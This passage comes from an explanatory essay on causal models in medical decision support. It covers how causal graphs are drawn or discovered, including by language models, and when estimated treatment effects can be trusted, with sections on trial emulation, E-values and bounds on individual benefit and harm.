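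Sick and Dürr's method, TRAM-DAG, lets the developer choose how readable each arrow is. At the simplest setting, an arrow has a single coefficient $\beta$, and raising the cause by one unit multiplies the odds of the outcome by $e^{\beta}$. A more flexible setting replaces the coefficient with a curve, and at the most flexible setting the arrow is not readable at all.

In *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (2026), Herzog, Dürr and colleagues applied this method to thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blocked artery in the brain. They trained a model on 1,275 patients from five European hospitals, using curves for age and stroke severity and a single coefficient for each other variable, including treatment. They compared its predictions with the results of MR CLEAN, a randomised trial of 500 patients.

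The model predicted that thrombectomy would increase the proportion of trial patients with a good outcome by 10.8 percentage points. The actual increase was 13.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 21.9, so the estimate was consistent with the trial. But the predicted proportions were much too high, at 49% with thrombectomy and 38% without it, compared with actual figures of 33% and 19%. Herzog and colleagues call the predictions "slightly over-optimistic" and suggest that differences between the two groups of patients may be responsible. The trial patients had more severe strokes, but the model already accounted for each patient's severity, so this should not have caused such a large gap if its severity curve was right.

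A single treatment coefficient also limits the effects the model can find. If a treatment doubles the odds of a good outcome, a patient's chance might rise from 20% to 33%, or from 90% to 95%, but it cannot fall. Herzog and colleagues' model therefore predicted a benefit for every patient in the trial and could not have identified anyone whom thrombectomy would harm. They chose this simplification because they had limited data. Readability helps here because a neurologist can see that the model uses one coefficient for everyone and ask whether that is realistic. But she could not have discovered the inflated recovery rates without comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes.

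## Where the graph comes from and how it can be checked

Zapata Gonzalez could give the models the correct causal graph because most of the data came from simulations. Developers of a hospital system don't have a correct graph. They can ask experts to draw one, run an algorithm that infers one from patient data, or have a language model propose one.

### Asking experts

Some graphs are fairly easy to draw. *Urinary tract infections in children* describes one for diagnosing these infections at a specialist hospital. A core team drafted it, and specialists in emergency medicine, microbiology, kidney medicine and other fields confirmed, corrected or extended it in workshops. Many of the arrows were uncontroversial because they joined events with a clear order, so the team didn't use a full formal consensus procedure.

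Drawing a graph for Covid-19 was harder. According to *Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes*, four groups of experts met online for two days and none finished a graph. A core group of four people then needed four more meetings to draft one for a single question, how infection affects the risk of dying within 12 months. To keep it readable, they merged related conditions, such as chronic heart disease and chronic kidney disease, into broader categories. But nobody can spot a wrong arrow to or from kidney disease if the graph only has a box for "comorbidities".

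The result also depends on whom the developers ask. *Building causal models in pain research* combined separate graphs made from published studies, from researchers and from people living with chronic pain. *Chronic low back pain causal risk factors identified by Mendelian randomization* started with links between all the variables. Two team members then graded the evidence for each link on a five-level scale, from expert opinion at the lowest level to study designs that control for confounding, such as twin studies, at the highest. With grades like these, readers can see how much support each link has.

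Experts may still disagree after discussing their differences. In *Probabilistic graphical model for the evaluation of the emotional and dramatic personality*, experts estimated how often people with and without certain personality disorders have particular symptoms. Their average agreement was 66% in the first round. In the second round they changed about 80% of the answers that had fallen outside the consensus range, but agreement rose only to 72%. A disagreement about an arrow can matter more than these disagreements about probabilities, because reversing one arrow was enough to reverse the advice in the 1,000-patient example.

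### What published graphs leave out

The main argument for a graph is that other people can object to it, but published articles often leave out the information they would need to do so. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed 234 health research articles that reported using causal graphs. Only 62% made a graph available, about half reported which variables the graph required adjusting for, and 21% stated exactly which effect the study aimed to estimate. The graphs had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. Twelve variables can have up to 66 arrows between them, so a typical graph contains more than 30 claims that one variable does not directly affect another.

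Graphs in the most prestigious medical journals are little better supported. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. Eleven graphs came with published evidence for their arrows, 11 with a statement that evidence existed, and 50 with neither. Eleven studies reported consulting experts. Only three graphs included a collider.

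In 39 of the 72 cases (54%), the researchers did not adjust for the variables that their own graph implied. Some left out confounders, usually because they had no data on them, and some adjusted for extra variables, including seven cases where the extra variables weren't in the graph. In these 39 cases, a reader who checked the graph would not have checked the analysis behind the result. Deng and Du did not investigate how much the mismatches changed the results. They also excluded studies that hadn't made their graphs available, so the whole literature may be less transparent than these figures suggest.

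Tennant and colleagues suggest that the mismatches may arise because researchers lack confidence in their graphs or fear criticism, and *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* repeats this suggestion. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) warns that even researchers who state all their assumptions may present them as a "laundry list" without examining whether they are plausible.

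### Inferring a graph from patient data

Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph, or part of one, from data. They are attractive when experts know too little, and *Toward a causal model of chronic back pain* argues that this is true of back pain. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose a pain clinic has these invented records of 1,000 patients.

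| Sleep | Severe pain | Patients | Patients with low mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Yes | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| Poor | No | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Good | Yes | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Good | No | 400 | 40 (10%) |

*Causal discovery methods in psychological research* describes the algorithm in four steps, which work as follows on these records.

1. The algorithm joins every pair of variables with a plain line.
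2. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent, either overall or among patients who are alike in other respects. Overall, 40% of patients with severe pain have low mood, compared with 23% of the others, so that line stays at first. But among poor sleepers the figure is 50% with or without severe pain, and among good sleepers it is 10% either way. The algorithm therefore removes the line between pain and mood. The lines from sleep to pain and from sleep to mood remain.
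3. It looks for colliders. If pain and mood had been independent before the algorithm took sleep into account, sleep would have to be their common effect. They weren't, so sleep is not a collider.
4. It adds any arrowheads needed to avoid creating new colliders. Here there are none to add.

The output is pain — sleep — mood, without a single arrowhead. Pain may disturb sleep, which lowers mood. Low mood may disturb sleep, which makes pain worse. Or poor sleep may cause both. If $a$ is pain, $b$ is sleep and $c$ is mood, the three graphs give these products:

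$$P(a)P(b \mid a)P(c \mid b) = P(c)P(b \mid c)P(a \mid b) = P(b)P(a \mid b)P(c \mid b)$$

All three equal $P(a,b)P(b,c)/P(b)$, so any records that fit one graph fit the other two equally well. The graphs differ only in what they imply about interventions. At present 40% of the patients have severe pain and 30% have low mood. The table shows what would happen if a treatment gave everyone good sleep.

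| Graph | Severe pain | Low mood |
|---|---|---|
| Pain → sleep → mood | 40% | 10% |
| Mood → sleep → pain | 20% | 30% |
| Pain ← sleep → mood | 20% | 10% |

Rocchi, Scutari and colleagues (2026) note in *Federated causal discovery in medicine* that causal discovery typically cannot identify the true graph. A doctor who wants to know whether treating insomnia will improve a patient's mood may therefore get no answer from the algorithm, however many records the clinic collects.

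The PC algorithm can work out the direction of some arrows. In the sepsis network from the last section, sepsis and dehydration were independent overall but associated among patients with low blood pressure. Only a collider produces this pattern, so the algorithm would correctly draw both arrows into blood pressure. Developers can also supply the order of events, since a later event cannot cause an earlier one. *Constructing Causal Life-Course Models* (2023) did this with a version of the algorithm for data collected over time, which it applied to records of Danish men from 1953 to 2017.

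### How discovery goes wrong

The algorithm relies on an assumption called faithfulness. *Identifying causal relationships of cancer treatment and long-term health effects* explains this as meaning that a direct causal link between two variables should show up as a correlation. The assumption can fail in intensive care. If nurses raise the dose of a drug whenever a patient's blood pressure drops, the pressure may stay so steady that the records show almost no correlation between dose and pressure. The algorithm would then remove the line between them, even though the drug works.

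The PC algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. If the clinic's patients had an unrecorded illness that disturbed their sleep and lowered their mood, the algorithm could keep a line between sleep and mood even if neither affected the other. Rocchi and colleagues add that how patients are selected and errors in measurement can produce false arrows. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for unrecorded causes but often leaves more of the graph undecided.

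Even if both assumptions hold, one error can lead to others. With only 50 patients' records, the algorithm could easily miss the difference between 40% and 23% and conclude that pain and mood were independent overall. It would then treat sleep as a collider, drawing arrows into it from both pain and mood. The clinic's graph would imply that treating insomnia helps neither pain nor mood, whereas all three correct candidates imply that it helps at least one.

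The graph also depends on the choice of variables and algorithm. *A longitudinal causal graph analysis investigating modifiable risk factors and obesity* reports that different variables gave slightly different graphs of obesity in European children, though the main conclusion stayed the same. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research*, a 2026 review, lists more than 20 algorithms.

### Tests with a known answer

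Researchers can test an algorithm on a disease whose causes they think they understand. *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms* compared the graphs from three algorithms with a reference graph of Alzheimer's disease that had eight arrows. The researchers ran each algorithm on 100 resampled versions of the data. These are the average results when the algorithms were given no background knowledge.

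| Algorithm | Share of proposed arrows that were right (precision) | Share of the true arrows found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| SEM | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| FCI | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| FGES | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Even with the best algorithm, more than half of the proposed arrows were wrong. FCI and FGES found some important links, such as the one between a risk gene and the protein amyloid-beta, but couldn't always determine their direction. These results come from the hardest of three settings, since in the other two the researchers supplied some knowledge in advance.

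Reference graphs like this are rare, so developers mostly test their algorithms on simulated data, which can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose a simulation has a chain $A \to B \to C$, in which each variable equals its cause plus random noise with a variance of 1. The variances of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are then 1, 2 and 3, so an algorithm could recover the causal order just by sorting the variables by variance. Sorting by variance fails on real data, where the variance depends on the units (a weight in grams has a million times the variance of the same weight in kilograms). In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021), Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald found that several successful algorithms benefited from this pattern and did much worse once the variables were rescaled to the same variance.

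Results from real experiments have also differed from those on simulated data. Mesinovic and colleagues discuss CausalBench, which tests algorithms on data from experiments that altered gene activity in single cells. Simulations had suggested that algorithms would do better if they used the results of such interventions, but the first algorithms to use them on CausalBench did no better than those that ignored them. Later algorithms improved substantially, partly by dropping the assumptions that causes never form loops and that the data include every common cause.

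Developers often build the graph by combining algorithms with expert judgement. *Structural Causal Model with Expert Augmented Knowledge* (2020), a study of oxygen therapy in intensive care, put each arrow to a vote among several algorithms. A critical care physician then helped the team decide whether to keep, reverse or remove it. A physician can easily correct an arrow from lung disease to age. But if the algorithms all miss the same hidden cause, a vote won't reveal it, and the final graph depends heavily on one person's judgement.

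Experts may also find it hard to judge a graph they did not draw. In *Learning debiased graph representations from the OMOP common data model*, cancer specialists rated graphs that algorithms had derived from registry data. The first three specialists struggled without anything to compare the graphs with, so the researchers added a hand-made graph of lung cancer as a reference. With this reference, the experts rated the automatic graphs below the hand-made one and found some arrows that made little sense. This weakens the claim that clinicians can check a causal model by looking at its graph, since a hospital would not have a reference graph to show them.

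### Graphs proposed by language models

Drawing a large graph by hand takes a long time. Cypko, Salim and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network*, cite about 40 hours of teamwork for a model with 94 variables and two to three years for one with more than 1,000. Their tool searches guidelines and textbooks on cancer of the larynx, then uses a language model to suggest variables and arrows from the passages it finds. A clinician accepts the suggestions, edits them or asks for others.

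Four clinicians each had an hour to model how doctors determine whether cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, and they produced networks of 9 to 14 variables. The most comprehensive network contained invalid causal links, some from the language model and some from the clinician's own edits. The two less experienced clinicians rarely changed the language model's suggestions, and most of their links were correct, mainly in the sense that they followed the tool's rules about which types of variable may affect which others.

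The researchers measured how well the tool found relevant passages, whether its answers matched them, and how demanding the clinicians found the work. The clinicians rated their workload at about 2 out of 7. Cypko and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced it, but nobody did the task without the tool for comparison. The study also did not test the finished networks on patient data. The language models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, are now several generations old. Newer ones might make fewer mistakes, but they would still be limited by what the guidelines and textbooks contain.

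*No Black Boxes* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a larger role. Its system, II-KEA, predicts which diagnoses a patient will receive at the next hospital admission. One agent summarises Wikipedia articles about the patient's diseases and diseases that often follow them. A second agent proposes a causal graph and revises it repeatedly, using a score for how well the graph fits past patients' diagnoses. A third agent uses the graph to make and explain a prediction. A doctor can add comments, for example to mention a particular interest in kidney disease.

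Han and colleagues tested the predictions on two sets of American hospital records, using a score that combines precision and recall. II-KEA scored 28.6 on the first set, against 25.4 for the best rival. On the second it scored 29.9, slightly behind the best rival's 30.2, although they describe it as ahead in the paper's text. Predictions got worse without the agent that draws the graph, so the graph seems to improve them.

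That does not show that the arrows are right, and Han and colleagues did not check them. The fit score could not have checked them either, because it would be the same for all three graphs of pain, sleep and mood, and it uses only whether a patient ever had each disease, not which came first. The evidence that the system is interpretable is a set of example cases. Han and colleagues did not test whether clinicians understood the graphs or found errors in them.

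### What patient data can refute

Patient data can contradict some of a graph's assumptions, wherever the graph comes from. *Etiology-specific variation in survival following non-traumatic spinal cord injury* notes that researchers can statistically check the independences a causal graph implies. For example, all three graphs of the pain clinic imply that pain and mood are independent among patients who sleep equally well. If 30% of good sleepers with severe pain had low mood, compared with 10% of other good sleepers, all three graphs would be wrong. Pain might affect mood directly, or something unrecorded might affect both, but researchers could not tell which from the data.

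Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. A small study may miss a real association, and every graph that implies the same independences passes the same tests. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, which is why no records could contradict Pearl's graph of drug, gender and recovery. At least one graph in Tennant and colleagues' review was like this. Leaving out arrows makes a graph easier to refute but adds assumptions.

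Researchers can also test a graph on a question whose answer they already know. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs, patients who regularly took their placebo pills died less often than those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the difference almost certainly came from confounding. *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to assess ways of creating graphs. Adjusting for the variables that a good graph identifies should make the apparent benefit disappear. If the benefit remains, either the graph is wrong or the data lack an important confounder.

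When several graphs remain plausible, Digitale and colleagues (2021) advise researchers to repeat the analysis with each one and report whether the results differ. The pain clinic could tell doctors that, according to two of the graphs, good sleep for everyone would cut low mood from 30% to 10%, and that according to the third it would make no difference. This would be less convenient than a single figure, but a doctor could see that the benefit depends on an arrow that nobody has shown to be correct.

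### Causal-washing

Developers who skip these checks risk causal-washing, which Mesinovic and colleagues say takes several forms. Some developers talk about causal discovery or causal reasoning but only measure associations. Others leave out the assumptions on which their causal claims depend, or support the claims only with predictive accuracy. Han and colleagues' system fits this last description, since they call its graphs causal but tested only its forecasts.

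In *Systematic Reconstruction of Disease Networks from Longitudinal Blood Data for Causal Discovery*, Duys Montealegre, Fulton and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring only associations. They wrote 105 synthetic blood-test profiles, each for a different disease, with readings from five days. They calculated which measurements rose and fell together, and wherever a correlation was strong enough, they added a "cause" with arrows to both measurements. In the profile for one type of anaemia, red cell count and haemoglobin have a correlation of 0.99. The imaginary patient received iron infusions on days 7 and 14, which could explain why both rose, but the graph contains only blood measurements and unnamed causes. They call their graphs hypotheses that need testing, but they also describe the outputs as "clinically actionable", which correlations in invented data cannot support.

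Khatibi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *PerCaM-Health*, which describes a system that learns a separate, changing graph for each patient. They write that the graph's arrows show candidate causes only if certain assumptions hold, including that the data capture the major confounders, and that readers should otherwise treat the arrows as predictive. They tested the system on partly simulated data because complete graphs of real patients are rarely available.

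To make such differences clear, Mesinovic and colleagues propose three tiers of evidence.

| Tier | What developers claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Causally inspired | The design uses causal ideas, but the learned relationships need not be causal | None for causation |
| Causally structured | The system learns a causal structure or estimates causal effects | Plausible assumptions and agreement with existing knowledge |
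| Causally validated | The system has discovered a new causal relationship | A plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups of patients, experiments or prospective studies of an intervention, and an analysis of how far the result depends on the assumptions |

A hospital could use these tiers to ask a supplier how well supported its causal claims are. The middle tier is the weakest point because existing knowledge can be wrong. Before the trials of dopamine, many doctors believed that it improved kidney health, and a graph based on that belief would have included the same mistake.

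Mesinovic and colleagues also suggest combining different kinds of evidence into a score, and illustrate it with an arrow from amyloid-beta to cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. In their example, laboratory research and repeated observations in patients support the arrow, while genetic studies and drug trials contradict it. With their weights, each side counts for 0.45, so the total is zero, which they interpret as a reason for caution. But a doctor considering a drug that removes amyloid should give the trials more weight than Mesinovic and colleagues do, because the trials tested whether removing it helps, whereas the repeated observations would look the same if amyloid were only a sign of the disease.

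## What must hold for an estimated effect to be true

A hospital with a correct causal graph can still get the wrong treatment effect. In the 1,000-patient example, adjusting for severity gave death risks of 22.5% with treatment and 30% without. Those figures are right only if the records and the patients also meet six conditions.

| Condition | Does the graph show it? | Can data test it? | What can analysts do if it fails? |
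|---|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding: the records contain enough variables to block every back-door path | Yes, if someone has drawn the missing variable | Only indirectly | Collect the variable, or calculate how strong it would have to be |
| Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment | No, because an arrow into treatment does not show whether doctors ever made exceptions | Yes, by counting, but with many variables most groups are tiny | Give advice only for patients who could have had either treatment |
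| A well-defined treatment: everyone listed as treated had the same thing, or differences that do not matter | No, because "treatment" is a single variable whatever it covers | Only if the records distinguish the versions | Specify the dose, timing and alternative, as a trial protocol would |
| Adequate measurement | Only if the true and recorded values are separate variables | Yes, by checking a sample against a better source | Link other records, or correct for a known error rate |
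| Unbiased selection: being in the data does not distort the comparison | Yes, if "included in the data" is a variable | Rarely, from the included patients alone | Start follow-up at the treatment decision, and trace the missing patients |
| Transfer: the effect is the same where the hospital uses the tool | Only if someone marks what differs between hospitals | Partly, since a hospital can compare its patients in advance but not their response | Reweight the estimate to the local patients, or run a local trial |

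### How each condition can fail

Many clinical examples come from RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using American insurance claims. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) mostly compare hazard ratios, which are below 1 when patients on the drug had fewer bad outcomes. They caution that when the trial and claims results disagree, the causes are hard to separate, so the explanation for any single case is tentative.

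Unmeasured confounding probably affected an attempt to reproduce SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug, using insurance claims. The trial found no effect on cardiovascular events, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. The hazard ratio from the claims was 0.65 before adjustment and 0.81 after matching patients on more than 100 characteristics. Patients in the comparison group took much cheaper drugs, and the researchers expected the groups to differ socially and economically in ways that claims data capture poorly.

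Researchers can look for hidden confounding by estimating a drug's effect on an outcome where they already know roughly what the effect is. RCT-DUPLICATE made 35 such checks, and 29 came out as expected. But these checks are weak evidence either way, because the SAVOR-TIMI analysis passed its check and still disagreed with its trial, while five of the six analyses that failed a check agreed well with theirs.

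Positivity was a problem for the 11 trials that used a loading dose or adjusted the dose on a schedule. Few patients in ordinary care had followed those schedules, so the team compared everyone who started each drug and assumed that doctors had chosen sensible doses. In the 1,000-patient example, if doctors had treated all 500 severe cases, nobody could observe how severe cases fare without treatment. The overall risk without treatment could then be anything from 5%, if no severe cases would have died, to 55%, if all of them would have. A regression would still produce a single figure by extrapolating from the mild cases.

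A poorly defined treatment may explain the sharpest disagreement. In IMPACT, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, the hazard ratio was 0.85, but the claims data gave a hazard ratio of 1.13, which suggests harm. Trial participants had to stop their existing maintenance drugs when they joined, and stopping can make the disease flare up for a while. Patients in ordinary care had no such rule. Both figures could be correct answers to different questions, and a graph with an arrow from "treatment" to "flare-up" would look the same for each.

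Insurance claims often lack what a study needs to measure because insurers record what they need for payment. The claims did not include causes of death, so the team counted all deaths instead of the cardiovascular deaths that trials had counted. Errors in measuring a confounder can distort the estimate more. Suppose staff in the 1,000-patient example record severity wrongly for a random 20% of patients. Adjusting for the recorded severity then gives death risks of 30.2% with treatment and 21.2% without, so the treatment appears to cause nine deaths per 100 patients when it actually prevents 7.5.

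Selection went wrong when claims analyses tried to reproduce trials that started heart drugs in hospital. Claims do not record drugs given there, so the analyses could include only patients who survived to collect a prescription after discharge. Their estimates were closer to no effect than the trials' (0.92 against 0.84 in one case). *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in a Swedish study based on IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. Patients who start late must first survive long enough to do so, and an analysis that attributes this survival to waiting makes a late start look better than it is. The Swedish researchers avoided this mistake and matched the trial's result, but the association reversed when they used traditional methods.

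An estimated effect doesn't transfer to patients who differ in ways that change it. In two studies using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Medicare, 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and the results differed clearly from the trial's. If a hospital knows which differences matter, it can correct for them. Suppose 20% of its patients are severe cases, instead of the 50% in the 1,000-patient example. Their overall risk of death would be 12% with treatment and 18% without, so the treatment would prevent six deaths per 100 patients. This correction assumes that severe cases respond equally well at both hospitals, which may be false if, for example, the staff at one have less experience with the treatment.

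### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Analysts can work out how much a confounder would matter even when they cannot measure it. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value for this purpose. Suppose that, beyond the variables in the adjustment, a hidden confounder is linked equally strongly to treatment and to outcome. The E-value is the weakest such link, expressed as a risk ratio, that could explain the whole estimated effect.

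In the 1,000-patient example the risk ratio is 22.5/30, or 0.75. For a ratio below 1 the calculation uses the inverse, which here is 1.33:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR-1)} = 1.33 + \sqrt{1.33 \times 0.33} = 2.0$$

A hidden factor that doubles the risk of death and is twice as common among untreated patients could make an ineffective treatment appear to reduce that risk by a quarter. Suppose, leaving out severity for simplicity, that frail patients have a 30% risk of death and others have 15%, whether or not they are treated. If all the untreated patients are frail but only half the treated ones are, 30% of the untreated and 22.5% of the treated will die.

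But a factor with these risk ratios may not explain the whole benefit. If 40% of the untreated and 20% of the treated were frail, both ratios would still be 2, but frailty alone would produce a risk ratio of 0.86, so part of the apparent benefit would remain. VanderWeele and Ding note that a confounder as strong as the E-value could explain an effect away, but might not.

No general cut-off separates a reassuring E-value from a worrying one. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, suggest comparing the E-value with how strongly the study's measured variables are associated with treatment and outcome. In the example, severe cases are four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and untreated severe cases die five times as often as untreated mild ones. A hidden factor much weaker than severity could therefore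 account for the whole benefit, so an E-value of 2.0 provides little reassurance here.

Chance weakens the result further. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.60 to 0.94, and the E-value for the upper limit is only 1.3. VanderWeele and Ding recommend reporting an E-value for the confidence limit as well as the main estimate, but 33 of the 87 articles in a survey that VanderWeele and Mathur discuss gave one only for the main estimate.

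Some findings are much sturdier. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk. The researchers had not adjusted for smoking. The E-value is 7.2, and it seems unlikely that smoking is so strongly related to both feeding and infection deaths. For breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, the risk ratio is 0.80 and the E-value just 1.8. (These are risk ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives conversions for odds ratios and hazard ratios when the outcome is common.)

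An E-value covers only confounding, so it would not have detected the wrongly recorded severity or the missing hospital deaths. It is also less useful when several confounders are unmeasured, because together they can be very strong.

Analysts can also show the confounding they have adjusted for. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley's rule for dividing credit to the gap between the raw comparison and the fully adjusted one. In the 1,000-patient example, treated patients died 15 percentage points more often in the raw figures and 7.5 points less often after adjustment, a gap of 22.5 points. Severity gets all the credit for this gap because it is the only variable. With 50 variables, a chart of these credits would show a doctor which ones the adjustment depends on most, and so which ones the hospital should record well. Ordinary SHAP values for a treatment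 effect instead show which variables make the effect larger or smaller.

However, the method assumes that the recorded variables are enough to account for all confounding. If nobody recorded frailty, it cannot appear in the chart, and a doctor who sees confounding divided among 50 variables may think the analysis has dealt with all of it.

### Benefit and harm to individual patients

Even if all six conditions hold, the risks of 22.5% and 30% do not determine how many patients the treatment saves. The table shows two very different possibilities that each fit both risks exactly.

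| Per 100 patients | Treatment kills nobody | Treatment kills as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 70 | 47.5 |
| Saved by treatment | 7.5 | 30 |
| Killed by treatment | 0 | 22.5 |
| Die either way | 22.5 | 0 |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that the limits for the proportion saved are

$$\max(0,\; p-q) \;\le\; P(\text{saved}) \;\le\; \min(p,\; 1-q)$$

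where $p$ is the chance of survival with treatment (77.5%) and $q$ is the chance without it (70%). The treatment therefore saves between 7.5% and 30% of patients. The proportion it kills is always 7.5 points lower, so it lies between 0% and 22.5%. Knowing a patient's severity helps somewhat. For a mild case, the chance of being saved is 5% to 10% and the chance of being killed is 0% to 5%, but for a severe case the ranges are 10% to 50% and 0% to 40%.

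If the treatment never kills anyone, it saves exactly 7.5% of patients. That assumption is reasonable for some treatments, but surgery and blood thinners do kill some patients who would otherwise have lived. A trial that compares only survival rates cannot test the assumption, because both columns of the table would give the same results. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal graph to narrow such ranges, though generally not to a single value.

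The uncertainty matters most when a hospital reviews a death. Even if a perfect trial had found these same two risks, the probability that a treated patient who died would have lived without treatment could be anything from 0% to 100%. For an untreated patient who died, the probability that treatment would have saved her could be anything from 25% to 100%. Researchers have tried using software to review past trauma and liver cancer cases in this way, but such software needs further assumptions to give a single probability.

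The same difficulty affects attempts to measure the harm done by decision support. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that make an expert choose from a shortlist. They define harm as an expert being wrong with the system when they would have been right alone. They can calculate how often this happens if they assume that shortening the list never misleads an expert as long as the right answer stays on it. Nobody can verify this assumption for individual decisions. A weaker version, about average accuracy, can be tested by experiment but gives only a range for how often harm occurs.

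*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) shows that combining a trial with records of patients' own choices can narrow the range. In its invented trial, 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

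Men's overall survival is therefore 70% when they choose for themselves, but it would be 21% if nobody took the drug. The drug must save at least the difference, which is 49% of men. Since its average benefit for men is only 28 percentage points, it must also kill 21% of them. Any woman the drug could save must either have taken it and survived or have avoided it and died. Only 28% of women fit either description, which equals the drug's average benefit for women, so it kills none of them.

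This reasoning requires patients to respond the same way whether they choose a drug or a trial assigns it, and both groups to come from the same population. Mueller and Pearl concede that clinical experts rarely rely on these assumptions, because taking part in a study can change how patients respond and trials select their participants strictly. The exact answer for men also depends on peculiar numbers, which imply that the men chose better than real patients are likely to. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) points out that every man who avoided the drug would have died on it, and every man who took it would have died without it.

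Doctors may not need these figures to choose a treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". They argue that a doctor should choose the treatment that gives similar patients the better chance of recovery. If she withheld the drug from men because it kills 21% of them, their survival would fall from 49% to 21%. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) also concludes, more generally, that policies that give extra weight to counterfactual harm usually lead to more deaths.

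Dawid and Senn are right about the treatment decision, which needs only a prediction under intervention. Individual harm is more relevant to research. Mueller and Pearl calculate that 70% of men would survive if doctors could identify those whom the drug would kill and give it only to the others. In the 1,000-patient example, finding a marker for such patients would save nobody if the first column of the table is true, but could prevent every remaining death if the second is.

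### How often estimates from records match trials

Across RCT-DUPLICATE's trials, the correlation between the trial results and the estimates from insurance claims was 0.82. For the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely, the correlation was 0.93, and 88% of the estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. For the 16 looser imitations, the correlation was 0.53, and only half the estimates fell within that interval.

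These results come from favourable conditions. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that insurance data seemed able to reproduce, and they defined "close" after seeing the comparisons. Removing one or two unusual trials moved the overall correlation to between 0.44 and 0.86. However, the team registered its methods in advance, and its estimates for two trials that were still running agreed with the eventual results.

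Wang and Tang's group later reviewed 106 comparisons from 49 studies, including most of those from RCT-DUPLICATE. All the studies used target trial emulation, which means designing an analysis of records as if it were a particular trial. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer emulations. The estimates were not too high or too low on average, but 41% of them differed from the trial's by 20% or more.

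Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreements come mainly from differences in design, not from an inherent weakness of observational data. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a follow-up to RCT-DUPLICATE, supports this by tracing much of the disagreement to treatment that began in hospital, drugs that participants had to stop taking, and effects that took time to appear. In the larger review, however, a model based on such differences explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement, so confounding and chance could account for much of the rest.

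In almost all these comparisons the trial came first, so the researchers could have known what result to expect. But a decision support system is most useful where no trial exists. The closest evidence is an earlier analysis, cited by Wang and colleagues, of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came before the trial. Those observational studies markedly overestimated treatment effects, perhaps partly because they were not designed as emulations. For deaths, the ratio between the observational and trial results averaged 1.31. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, found no significant difference on average but extreme differences in 43% of pairs.

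A carefully designed study can therefore often recover a drug's average effect from records. There is much less evidence about surgery or devices, which account for seven of the 106 comparisons. The comparisons concern each trial's overall result, so they also provide little evidence about estimates for particular kinds of patient, which a decision support system would show.

### Whether the assumptions are too strong

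Mueller and Pearl note that people who run trials tend to distrust observational studies, partly because the assumption of no confounding is hard to test. Some of the other conditions are also hard to test, and a doctor could reasonably ask why she should accept advice that depends on all six.

Defenders of causal models can reply that treatment advice based on predictions depends on the same conditions without stating them. A doctor who stops a patient's blood pressure drugs because the PREDICT equations give a lower risk without them is assuming, among other things, that there is no unmeasured confounding. Researchers often don't address this either. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a sample of 69 papers that did not report E-values, of which 52 did not mention unmeasured confounding.

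This reply rebuts the view that a predictive model is a safer basis for choosing treatments because it assumes less, but it doesn't show that the causal estimate is good enough to use. VanderWeele and Mathur accept that a study that lacks data on three or four important confounders probably cannot produce a reasonable estimate. A hospital in that position should follow existing trial evidence or run a trial. Listing the assumptions helps only if someone is prepared to reject the estimate because of them. The reply is also no argument against tools that only forecast, or that find patients for care that trials already support.

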